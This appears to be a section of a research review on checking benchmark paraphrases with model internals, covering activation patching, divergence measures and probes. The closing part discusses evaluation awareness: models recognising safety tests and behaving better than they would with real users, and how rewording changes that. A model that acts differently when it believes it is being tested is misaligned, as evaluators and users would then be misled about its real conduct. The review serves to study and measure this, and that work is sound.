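*From Associations to Activations* gives an overall figure for how often a model's internal states and behaviour disagree, although for single words instead of questions. It reports more than 17.5 million trials with eight models and 5,000 common nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model picked the two words most related to a given noun from a list of 16. In a free-association task, it produced five related words of its own.

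From these responses, the researchers calculated how similar each pair of nouns was in the model's behaviour, then compared this with the centred cosine similarity of the nouns' hidden states. The correlation averaged 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Even a correlation of 0.43 means that one measure accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other.

The two measures also agree only weakly for individual words. On average, only one of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the forced-choice data was also among its five nearest by hidden state. This overlap is far better than chance, which would give about one in a thousand, but hidden-state closeness would still be a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a particular pair.

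A model's hidden-state similarities matched those of the other seven models (correlation 0.74) much better than they matched its own behaviour. So the geometry seems to reflect mostly word relations that all the models have learned, and less of what makes their choices differ. A paraphrase check based on it might detect that two questions are about the same thing but still predict poorly whether a given model will answer them differently.

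Some of the mismatch comes from how the researchers measured behaviour. Free association did worse largely because the models could reply with any word, which left few shared responses to compare. A single right or wrong answer per wording is a coarse measure too. Evaluators could better test whether internal closeness predicts behaviour by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer, or by sampling several answers to each wording.

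## Swapping internal states between two wordings

A similarity score measures how far apart two hidden states are, but not whether the difference affects the answer. Activation patching tests this more directly by replacing a hidden state from one wording with the matching state from the other. If the two wordings pose the same question, the swap should leave a right answer unchanged and may correct a wrong one.

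Suppose a model answers 25 to the lamp item but 55 to its paraphrase. A researcher would:

1. Run the original and save its hidden states.
2. Run the paraphrase and, at one layer and one token, overwrite the hidden state with the matching one from the original.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.
4. Repeat this at other layers and tokens to find out where the swap changes the answer.

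*Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow if-then rules, measures the effect with the gap between two answers' scores. For the lamp item, let M be the score of "25" minus the score of "55". Then

R = (M_patched − M_paraphrase) / (M_original − M_paraphrase)

R is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it closes the whole gap. If M is 2 for the original, −1 for the paraphrase and 0.5 after the swap, R is 0.5 and the answer has changed back to 25. Because a swap can break the model, the study counts a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

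### Choosing what to swap

Copying too much makes the result trivial. If a researcher replaces every token's state at some layer with the original's, the later layers just repeat the original's run, which is why *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls this uninformative. Copying the last token's state in the final layer is nearly as trivial, because the model computes its next word from that state. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves out the final layer for this reason. In both cases, the paraphrase's run would produce the original's answer even if the two items were unrelated.

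An unchanged answer after a swap does not by itself show that the model represents the two wordings alike, because the model may not use the swapped state at all. A useful test therefore also needs near-miss rewrites. At the same layer and token, swapping in a state from a paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged, while swapping in one from a near-miss rewrite should change it. Dasgupta and colleagues made this comparison, but they measured next-token probabilities rather than whether answers were correct.

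Step 2 also assumes that each token has a counterpart in the other wording, which is rarely true of real paraphrases. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs with different numbers of tokens. That works for typos and single-word replacements but would exclude most paraphrases, including the lamp item's. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) fills the shorter text with padding tokens and warns that the padding may itself change the model's answer.

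*Temporal Preference Concepts* uses prompts with fixed headings. It matches the headings across two prompts, then pairs the tokens in each section by relative position, so a token halfway through a section is paired with the token halfway through the matching section. In ordinary prose, this could pair "Monday" with "Tuesday" if a paraphrase reordered the clauses. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) labels stretches of text by their role, such as the subject, and treats each stretch as one position regardless of length. This suits paraphrases better, but someone has to define the roles, and it leaves open how to copy the states of a three-token stretch into a one-token stretch.

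The simplest solution is to swap only the last token of the prompt, which every text has.

### A swap that works on negations

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) swapped the last token's internal state between different wordings of 239 political statements. Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. One statement was that organisers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate. Some rewrites kept the meaning, for example by using the passive or by starting with "It is the vaccination certificate that". Others reversed the meaning with "not" or "unable".

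The researchers copied internal states from the model's run on the original wording into its run on the rewrite, then measured how much of the difference in ratings disappeared. Copying the full output of a middle-to-late layer removed the most of this difference. The pattern was broadly similar for rewrites that kept the meaning and rewrites that reversed it.

For the reversed statements, they patched only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its opinion. The swap therefore replaced an appropriate response to the negated statement with the response to the original. An evaluator who took a successful swap as proof of equivalence would accept "should not be able to" as a paraphrase of "should be able to". The swap shows that the last token's state encodes the model's opinion by that depth, regardless of the question.

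### Patching failures on school mathematics

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) comes closest to testing the proposal on benchmark items. The researchers made 677 pairs of original and reworded problems from GSM8K. They changed only the characters' names in 341 pairs and only the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example by changing "$5" to "5 dollars" or "60%" to "60 percent". Few rewordings are more faithful to the original. They counted a flip when a model answered the original correctly and the rewording incorrectly.

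For the first 60 flips in each model, they copied hidden states from the original run into the reworded run, one layer at a time, at the tokens where the two texts diverged. In a separate test, they instead set the output of one block of the network at a time to zero. The last column gives the result for feed-forward blocks.

| | Flips, changed names | Flips, changed number format | Flips, all pairs | Repaired by copying states | Repaired by switching off a block |
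|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow stretch of the network where patching can interrupt them, while the other two models' failures are more spread out. With 60 cases per model, Llama's true recovery rate could be between about 59% and 82%, so the difference between the models is real.

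It is much less clear what the repairs mean. In all three models, switching off a block repaired at least as many failures as copying states did, even though it brings in nothing from the original wording. With around 30 layers to try, disturbing one or another may well change a wrong answer back to the right one. Some of Llama's 43 repairs could have the same cause. Ruling this out would require swapping in states from unrelated problems or making random changes of the same size, and Han and colleagues report neither.

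The zero for Qwen is also odd. If two texts differ only in a name of the same length, replacing that name's vectors before the first layer would reproduce the original run exactly, so patching just after the first layer should still repair a fair number of failures. Mismatched tokens could explain the zero, since the paper doesn't describe how "$5" was aligned with "5 dollars".

Some of the flips may be scoring errors. The prompt instructed the models to write the final answer after a marker. A model that has read "5 dollars" may write "18 dollars" there instead of "$18", and a strict scoring program could count that as a flip. Han and colleagues don't describe how they compared answers, but such errors would help explain why changing a currency sign did so much more damage than changing names.

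### Whether internal divergence predicts flips

Han and colleagues also tested whether differences inside the model predict which pairs flip. This is the most direct evidence on the proposed check because it relates an internal comparison to right and wrong answers on reworded benchmark items. They used the logit lens to read a next-token prediction from every layer for both wordings, then computed two measures from these predictions.

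The first divergence layer is the earliest layer at which the two wordings have different top tokens. In all three models, it came earlier for pairs that flipped than for pairs that didn't. In Mistral, for example, the averages were layer 9.1 and layer 11.6.

The cascading amplification index (CAI) measures how steadily the two predictions move apart after that. Let Δₗ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them at layer l. This is a symmetric relative of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two. If l₀ is the first divergence layer and L the last layer, then

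CAI = (1 / (L − l₀)) Σ 1[Δₗ₊₁ > Δₗ], summed from l = l₀ to L − 1

The CAI is the share of steps at which the divergence, Δ, grows. If Δ runs 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, it grows in three of four steps and the CAI is 0.75. Values a tenth as large would give the same CAI, so it doesn't measure how far apart the predictions are. In Mistral, the CAI averaged 0.616 for flipped pairs and 0.545 for the others.

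Researchers usually judge such a predictor by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair is scored as more likely to flip than a randomly chosen pair that didn't flip, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column below gives the AUC of a rule that predicts a flip whenever the rewording changed a number format, without using the model's internal representations. These values are calculated from the flip rates above and do not appear in the paper.

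| | First divergence layer | CAI | Type of rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.540 | 0.593 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.605 | 0.560 | 0.63 |

For a yes-or-no rule like this one, the AUC is the average of the share of flips it flags and the share of other pairs it leaves unflagged. In Mistral, 212 of the 305 flips came from number formats, and 248 of the 372 other pairs came from name changes, which gives (0.695 + 0.667) / 2 ≈ 0.68. So the kind of edit predicts flips at least as well as either internal measure in every model. The internal measures might still help predict flips among edits of one kind, but Han and colleagues don't report separate AUCs for names and number formats.

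Even the best of these AUCs is too low for a usable threshold. If the CAI scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.679, a threshold that catches 80% of the flips would also reject about 57% of the unflipped pairs. In Mistral, it would accept only 220 of the 677 pairs, and 61 of those (28%) would be flips. With an AUC of 0.54, a threshold that catches 80% of the flips would reject about 76% of the unflipped pairs.

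The differences between the groups are still highly statistically significant, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the CAI in Mistral. A p-value that small means that the averages differ, but individual pairs from different groups can still overlap a great deal.

A better internal measure might do better than this. Both measures rely on the logit lens, which is often unreliable in early layers, and neither is the cosine similarity that an evaluator would probably use. Only a change from right to wrong counts as a flip here, so the comparison group also includes pairs where the model changed from wrong to right. For the first divergence layer, the effect sizes in one of the paper's tables would imply AUCs of about 0.73 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen, although the p-values next to them fit the lower figures better. These are also older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may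 behave differently.

A better predictor of flips would not be a better check of paraphrases, though. All 677 rewordings were meant to be faithful, so every rejected pair is a false rejection, and rejecting flips discards the failures that an evaluator wants to keep. The set contains no near-miss rewrites, so the experiment can't measure a false acceptance rate.

### Asking for the right option or the wrong ones

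In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed their prompts to avoid the token-matching problem. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions with one of two instructions, either to reason step by step and pick the correct options or to do the same and pick the wrong ones. They padded the instructions to equal length and ended each prompt with a new token that the models had never seen in training. That token's state depends on everything before it and is at the same position in both prompts.

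The two instructions produced clearly separable states at this token, mostly in the middle layers. The separation largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. They then swapped the states across a block of layers (11 to 20 in Qwen, 21 to 40 in GLM) and had the models answer. The test covered 4,607 questions from 17 MMLU subjects and 1,015 Chinese medical questions. Overlap is the number of questions answered correctly under both instructions, divided by the number answered correctly under at least one.

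| | Correct, asked for the right option | Correct, asked for the wrong ones | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that these states affect the models' decisions, and their controls support that. Replacing the state with zeros or random numbers changed the responses far more than swapping it between the two wordings did, so the responses depend on what the state contains.

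But both accuracy figures rose in every row after the swap, and on the medical questions Qwen's rose above what either prompt had achieved before. The swap therefore evidently did more than carry one prompt's answer over to the other, which would have made the two figures change places and left the overlap the same. Part of the gain may be better agreement between two slightly different versions of the instruction, since each figure counts a question only if the model got it right under both.

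The two prompts probably don't ask the same question. Gao and colleagues call them logically equivalent because anyone who knows the right option also knows the wrong ones, but the literal answers differ. If B is correct, the answer to one prompt is B and the answer to the other is A, C and D. Changing "correct" to "wrong" is therefore a near-miss rewrite in this report's terms, and a sound check should find that the internal states differ. Separable states here don't suggest that real paraphrases would also produce separable states.

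The two prompts may also test different abilities, since a model can recognise a right answer without being able to say what is wrong with the others. The researchers had considered other contrasts, such as the same instruction in Chinese and English, which is closer to a paraphrase. They rejected that one because the states differed at almost every depth, probably just due to the language.

The method may not transfer to ordinary prompts. Swapping internal states at the last ordinary token barely changed the responses, and when the researchers moved the added token to earlier positions, more than 95% of the outputs became incoherent or useless.

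### Flips in a medical model

Swapping a single feature of a state, instead of the whole vector, makes it easier to tell what causes a flip. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) does this with MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. Its benchmark has 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases. A language model filtered the paraphrases, keeping only those it classified as having the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. Flip rates across nine models ranged from 3% to 37%.

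They collected 158 clear flips from MedGemma. In all of them, a text-embedding model had given the two questions a cosine similarity above 0.95, so a check based on text embeddings with that threshold would have accepted every one. A sparse autoencoder then split the last token's state at layer 17 into separate features, and one of these, number 3818, often changed a lot between the two wordings. The researchers removed only that change:

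x_patched = x_paraphrase − Δf · w

Here Δf is how much more active the feature was for the paraphrase, and w is the direction it adds to the state. On average this recovered 45% of the lost margin between "yes" and "no", and it reversed 23 of the 158 flips. On 158 pairs without a flip, it changed almost nothing. Because the intervention is small and has a control, this is better evidence of a cause than the repairs in *Fragile Reasoning*, but it leaves 85% of the flips in place.

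The feature also predicted flips better than Han and colleagues' measures. Its AUC was 0.76 at layer 17 and between 0.58 and 0.73 at the other layers tested. Text-embedding similarity was nearly the same for flipped and unflipped pairs (0.966 and 0.969 on average). On new data, the AUC at layer 17 would probably be somewhat lower, since the researchers chose the layer for its predictive power and the feature because it changed in flips.

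Nobody knows exactly what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as active for formal clinical phrasing and nearly inactive for casual phrasing such as "Does this show X?" A companion paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), reports strong activation for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and none for the formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" It concludes that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about exclusion. But its main example is a jump in activation from 0 to 268 between "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?", which both ask about presence.

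These readings have opposite consequences for a paraphrase check, which should ignore a difference in formality but detect a switch from "Is there" to "Can you exclude", because that switch reverses the right answer. An evaluator who removed the feature from the comparison to eliminate differences in style might also remove a real difference in meaning.

### Training a model to be consistent

The companion paper also tries to repair the flips by training. Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma only to give the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" to both wordings of a question. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which made it perfectly consistent and no better than chance. They then added a term for accuracy:

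Loss = ½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)] − log p(correct) − log q(correct)

where p and q are the model's yes-or-no probabilities for the two wordings. After training on 500 pairs, the flip rate on 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy changed only from 84.2% to 82.3%, which could be chance. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, which it had not trained on, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

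Adjusting layers 0 to 10 reduced the differences in margin more than adjusting layers 15 to 19, which surround the identified feature. Evidently, the layer where a difference between wordings shows most clearly is not always the best place to remove it.

Greater consistency can also come with lower accuracy or less reliance on the image. In *PSF-Med*, a version of the model with adjustments in all 34 layers had the lowest flip rate of any model on the American X-rays, at 3.3%, but its accuracy on the Spanish ones was 40%, against 59% for the untrained model. The larger MedGemma 27B flipped about half as often as the 4B model on one set of questions, but it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, compared with 66% for the 4B model. Some of the larger model's consistency probably comes from relying less on the image.

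Training for consistency often helps on ordinary text questions. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the difficult paraphrases from their generator. The share of factual questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, without an answer key, to give every wording of a question the answer it already gives to most of them. Across 11 datasets, this raised agreement between wordings by 11.6% on average, and accuracy (measured by the F1 score) by 8.9%. When the majority answer is wrong, however, the training makes the model give that wrong answer more consistently.

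This method compares the model's output probabilities, but others train the hidden states directly. Hejabi and colleagues describe one that makes the states more similar for paraphrased instructions and less similar for examples with the same instruction but different content.

Training a model to give paraphrases similar internal states makes similarity harder to use as evidence. Without that training, close states for two wordings are evidence about how the model processes them. After it, a high score may only reflect the pair's resemblance to pairs in the training set. Suppose a paraphrase scores 0.92 and a near-miss rewrite 0.80 before training, and they score 0.99 and 0.95 afterwards. The model may well have become more consistent, but a threshold of 0.9 that used to separate the two now accepts both. Near-miss rewrites are especially likely to be accepted by mistake because they share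 so many words with the original, unless the training explicitly pushes their states away from the original's.

Rizwan and colleagues' small network transforms hidden states before comparing them. It doesn't raise the same difficulty, because it leaves the model under test unchanged. If developers have trained the model itself for consistency, an evaluator has to measure both error rates again, using near-miss rewrites of a kind the training didn't include. Developers of closed models rarely publish enough about their training for an outsider to know whether this is necessary, so it's safer to assume it is.

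## Comparing only the property that the test is about

Instead of comparing whole hidden states, an evaluator can train a probe for the one property that matters and compare its scores on the two wordings. For the lamp item, that property could be whether Tuesday's sales were lower than Monday's. The evaluator would:

1. Collect a few hundred other problems in varied wording, half with lower sales on the second day and half with higher.
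2. Train a probe on their hidden states. From a state h, it computes p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where training sets w and b so that p is near 1 for lower sales and near 0 for higher.
3. Compute p for both wordings and accept the pair if the two values are close.

The original might score 0.95, the paraphrase 0.91 and the near-miss rewrite 0.06. But a rewording that changed 15 lamps to 16 would also score about 0.95, so the evaluator needs a probe for every property the answer depends on. This is feasible for simple properties like this one, but not for a broad ability such as reasoning.

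If a faithful paraphrase changes the score, the model may represent the property differently in the new wording, or the probe may have learned a feature of the original wording that happened to correlate with the property in its training examples. Suppose a model represents true statements as (1, 0) and false ones as (−1, 0), but represents their rewordings as (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the originals uses only the first number, so its AUC on the rewordings is 0.5, no better than guessing. A probe trained on the rewordings separates them perfectly, so the information is still there. A probe trained on both can add the two numbers and separate true from false statements in either wording. If a retrained probe also fails, the model has probably lost the property, or represents it at another layer or in a form that this kind of probe can't use.

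### Truth signals in altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta and the University of Zurich did this kind of retraining for one property, whether a statement is true. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families. The statements came from four datasets (the abstract says five). One dataset contains simple true-or-false statements. The other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, contain questions, and the researchers joined each question to a right or wrong answer.

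They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, the inverted word order of the film character Yoda, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They measured how well three methods separated true statements from false ones. Two were probes on the last token's hidden state, one linear and one a small neural network. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answer letters.

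For each altered version, they also measured perplexity, which is higher the less a model expects a text. They fitted a line to AUC against perplexity, so a negative slope means that truth became harder to detect as the text became stranger. On the original statements, Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. These are some of the slopes for the neural-network probe, with standard errors:

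| | True-or-false statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.68 ± 0.15 | −0.54 ± 0.17 | −0.66 ± 0.23 | −1.66 ± 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance to the training data across the models and datasets they tested. They think this probably explains much of the brittleness in benchmark scores. The decline is clear in most of the models, but none of Gemma-3 4B's four slopes clearly differs from zero.

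The sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a standardised slope with a single predictor can't go below −1. They may be percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity, in which case Llama 3.1 8B would lose about four points on simple statements for every ten units. The perplexity also comes from the model under test. Altered text usually has lower perplexity under a large model than under a small one, so the same loss of AUC would give the large model a steeper slope. The 70B model may therefore be less fragile than the table suggests.

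Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so they can largely rule out that the probe had merely learned the original wording. For example, earlier work had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, but when Haller and colleagues trained on negated statements, with the true and false labels swapped, AUC didn't fall. So the earlier failure came from the probe, and the model's representation still separated true from false.

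The results for the other alterations could have causes besides a change in how the model represents truth. A typo in a name can change what a statement claims, and translation software makes mistakes, so some labels may now be wrong. The researchers chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, but another layer might better separate the true altered statements from the false ones. Random noise also makes a probe's task harder, so the probe may need more training examples to reach the same AUC.

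They didn't test natural paraphrases, because they found it hard to generate ones that were unusual enough and kept the meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a milder test on Qwen2-7B, in which answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions got prefixes such as "To be precise". The prefixes reduced the performance of a probe for correct answers by 7.2%. In the part of the model's internal state that best separated right from wrong answers, correctness produced about 17 times as much variation as phrasing. However, that part was chosen because it separated them, and the prefixes didn't change the wording of the answers themselves.

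A high AUC isn't enough to justify accepting individual pairs. If the scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.96 means that the best threshold classifies about 89% of statements correctly. If errors on the two wordings were independent, the probe would classify them differently in about 19% of faithful pairs. The errors are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but unusual phrasing would raise it.

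### An honesty direction that failed on reworded questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. She then trained a linear probe to tell which copy a hidden state came from. On TruthfulQA, the probe's AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model.

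Zolfaghari then applied the probe to 106 reworded questions at each of three levels: synonyms, changed sentence structure, and translation into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. She concludes that the direction depends substantially on the surface phrasing of the training questions.

That explanation fits poorly with another of her results. The same kind of probe, trained on TruthfulQA, had an AUC above 0.99 on MMLU questions in four of the five models and 0.91 in the fifth. A probe that relied on TruthfulQA's phrasing should do worse on unrelated questions about chemistry and history than on rewordings of TruthfulQA.

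A possible explanation is that the model copies had changed. Zolfaghari fine-tuned them with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small add-on modules called adapters. After losing the original computing environment, she ran the paraphrase test with adapters that may have had a different configuration. If the probe had learned to recognise the first pair of adapters, it would work with that pair and fail with a new one, however the questions were worded.

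One of her controls makes this plausible. She trained two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction separating them was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, which she takes as evidence that the two signals are largely distinct. But every pair of adapters may differ in its own direction, so the honesty probe may also have been recognising adapters. Running the original questions through the adapters from the paraphrase test would help show whether it was, but she reports no such test.

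The drop to near chance is therefore weak evidence about paraphrases. An evaluator also couldn't use the probe as it stands to check paraphrases, because the probe distinguishes two versions of a model and the evaluator has only one.

### Statements that should get opposite scores

A useful probe also has to respond when the meaning changes. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, AAAI 2026) tested this on 16 models with matched harmful and safe statements. Some pairs differ only by the word "not". Others differ in most of their wording, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

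They used contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. It adds "Yes" or "No" to each statement and looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident scores that add up to 1. Let s₊ and s₋ be the scores of the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ those of the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

The contradiction index is high when the probe's scores imply agreement with both statements or with neither. If the safe statement scores 0.92 for agreement and 0.08 for rejection, and the harmful one scores 0.11 and 0.89, the index is 0.17, which indicates little contradiction. A second measure, polar consistency, shows whether agreeing with one statement gets about the same score as rejecting the other.

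In the larger models, average polar consistency differed by only 0.030, and the contradiction index by 0.073, between a dataset made entirely by negation and one that also included the freer pairs. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the measures by 0.274 and 0.322. The probe can't have relied only on whether "not" was present, because the word was about equally common in harmful and safe statements. The results suggest it responded to what "not" does to the meaning, although a strange string could also disturb the hidden states in other ways.

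Sadiekh and colleagues describe the small differences as robustness to rephrasing. But the two datasets contain different statements, and the figures are averages over many layers, so the results don't show that one statement would get the same score in two wordings. An evaluator could adapt the design by giving the probe an original statement, a faithful paraphrase and a negated version. The original and the paraphrase should get nearly equal scores, and the negated version should get the opposite score.

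### Whether the model takes the item for a test

Whether a model recognises a safety test is a property that can matter even though it isn't part of the question. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Two wordings with the same meaning can differ in how much they look like a test item. The lamp problem with four lettered options looks like a benchmark item, while "Quick one, we sold 40 lamps on Monday and 15 fewer yesterday, so what was yesterday's total?" looks like a message from a shopkeeper. The arithmetic and the answer are the same. This difference hardly matters in a test of subtraction, but it could change the result of a test of whether a model helps with fraud.

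In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this property in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They subtracted the model's average state in deployment contexts from its average state in test contexts and used the resulting direction as a probe. The best probes from six training sets had AUCs between 0.642 and 0.829 on a standard set of test and deployment prompts. They chose one with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. Across four sets of deception tests, this probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like.

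Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the difference between testing and deployment. But they noticed that prompts classified as tests had more structure and formatting, and that the probe sometimes classified users' mathematics questions as tests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that a classifier that only counts words separates tests from users' requests in the same standard set with an AUC of 0.993. Words like "choice" mark the tests, and words like "write" and "message" mark the requests. A probe could therefore score well on this set by detecting format.

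A probe also depends on the wording of its training prompts. Noël built probes from prompts that contained the same tasks but used different wording to announce a test or a real conversation. Two probes built with the same announcements on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while probes built with different announcements averaged only 0.37. So two evaluators who announced the test differently could disagree about whether a paraphrase had changed the model's awareness. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine or ten sets of announcements, and comparing wordings of an item may well take several too.

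The most direct test of format is Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026). She had a language model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions, then applied probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
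| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The figures are the shares of requests that each probe classified as tests. The ordinary probe had learned to separate benchmark questions from chat, and changing only the format reversed its classification of nearly all the requests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. The second probe's training data included both formats in both categories, so format alone did not determine the label.

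Devbunova concludes that the second probe succeeded because it had learned to distinguish testing from deployment. The probe may instead have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, since all the conversational tests came from one dataset. The 94.5% could mean that the ordinary probe detected only the format, or that the model really represents anything in benchmark format as a test. Training the second probe to label these requests as deployment doesn't show which is true, because the label is based on where a request came from, not on how the model represents it. The rewrites also aren't strict paraphrases, since turning an open request into multiple choice adds answer options.

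A model's written output is of limited help in checking such a probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with signs of awareness in the written output of six open models. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, about what would be expected from random directions. At least 93.9% of the outputs contained no sign of awareness, which leaves little for a probe to predict. Still, pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction increased mentions of being tested in the four models where this was tried. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes even if probe scores don't predict which prompts will make the model mention a test.

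Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring how rewording affects a model's awareness of being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the response as aware if any description mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

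Claude then rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. A chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. On all eleven, measured awareness was lower than or the same as with the original prompts, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

This is evidence that rewording the same task can change a model's awareness of being tested, but the descriptions are often wrong in their details. The describing model may also be reacting partly to format, since a reply to a chatty message looks different from a reply to an exam question. In a separate experiment that supports the measure, pushing the hidden states towards a direction for being tested raised measured awareness, and pushing them away lowered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure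 as relative only, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

They report averages for whole evaluations and checked only a sample of the rewrites to confirm that the meaning was unchanged. No study appears to have taken pairs that people had confirmed as paraphrases, measured awareness in both wordings, and recorded whether the model's behaviour changed when its awareness did. Without such a study, an evaluator can't tell how often a faithful rewording of a safety test changes the result by making the test easier or harder to recognise.
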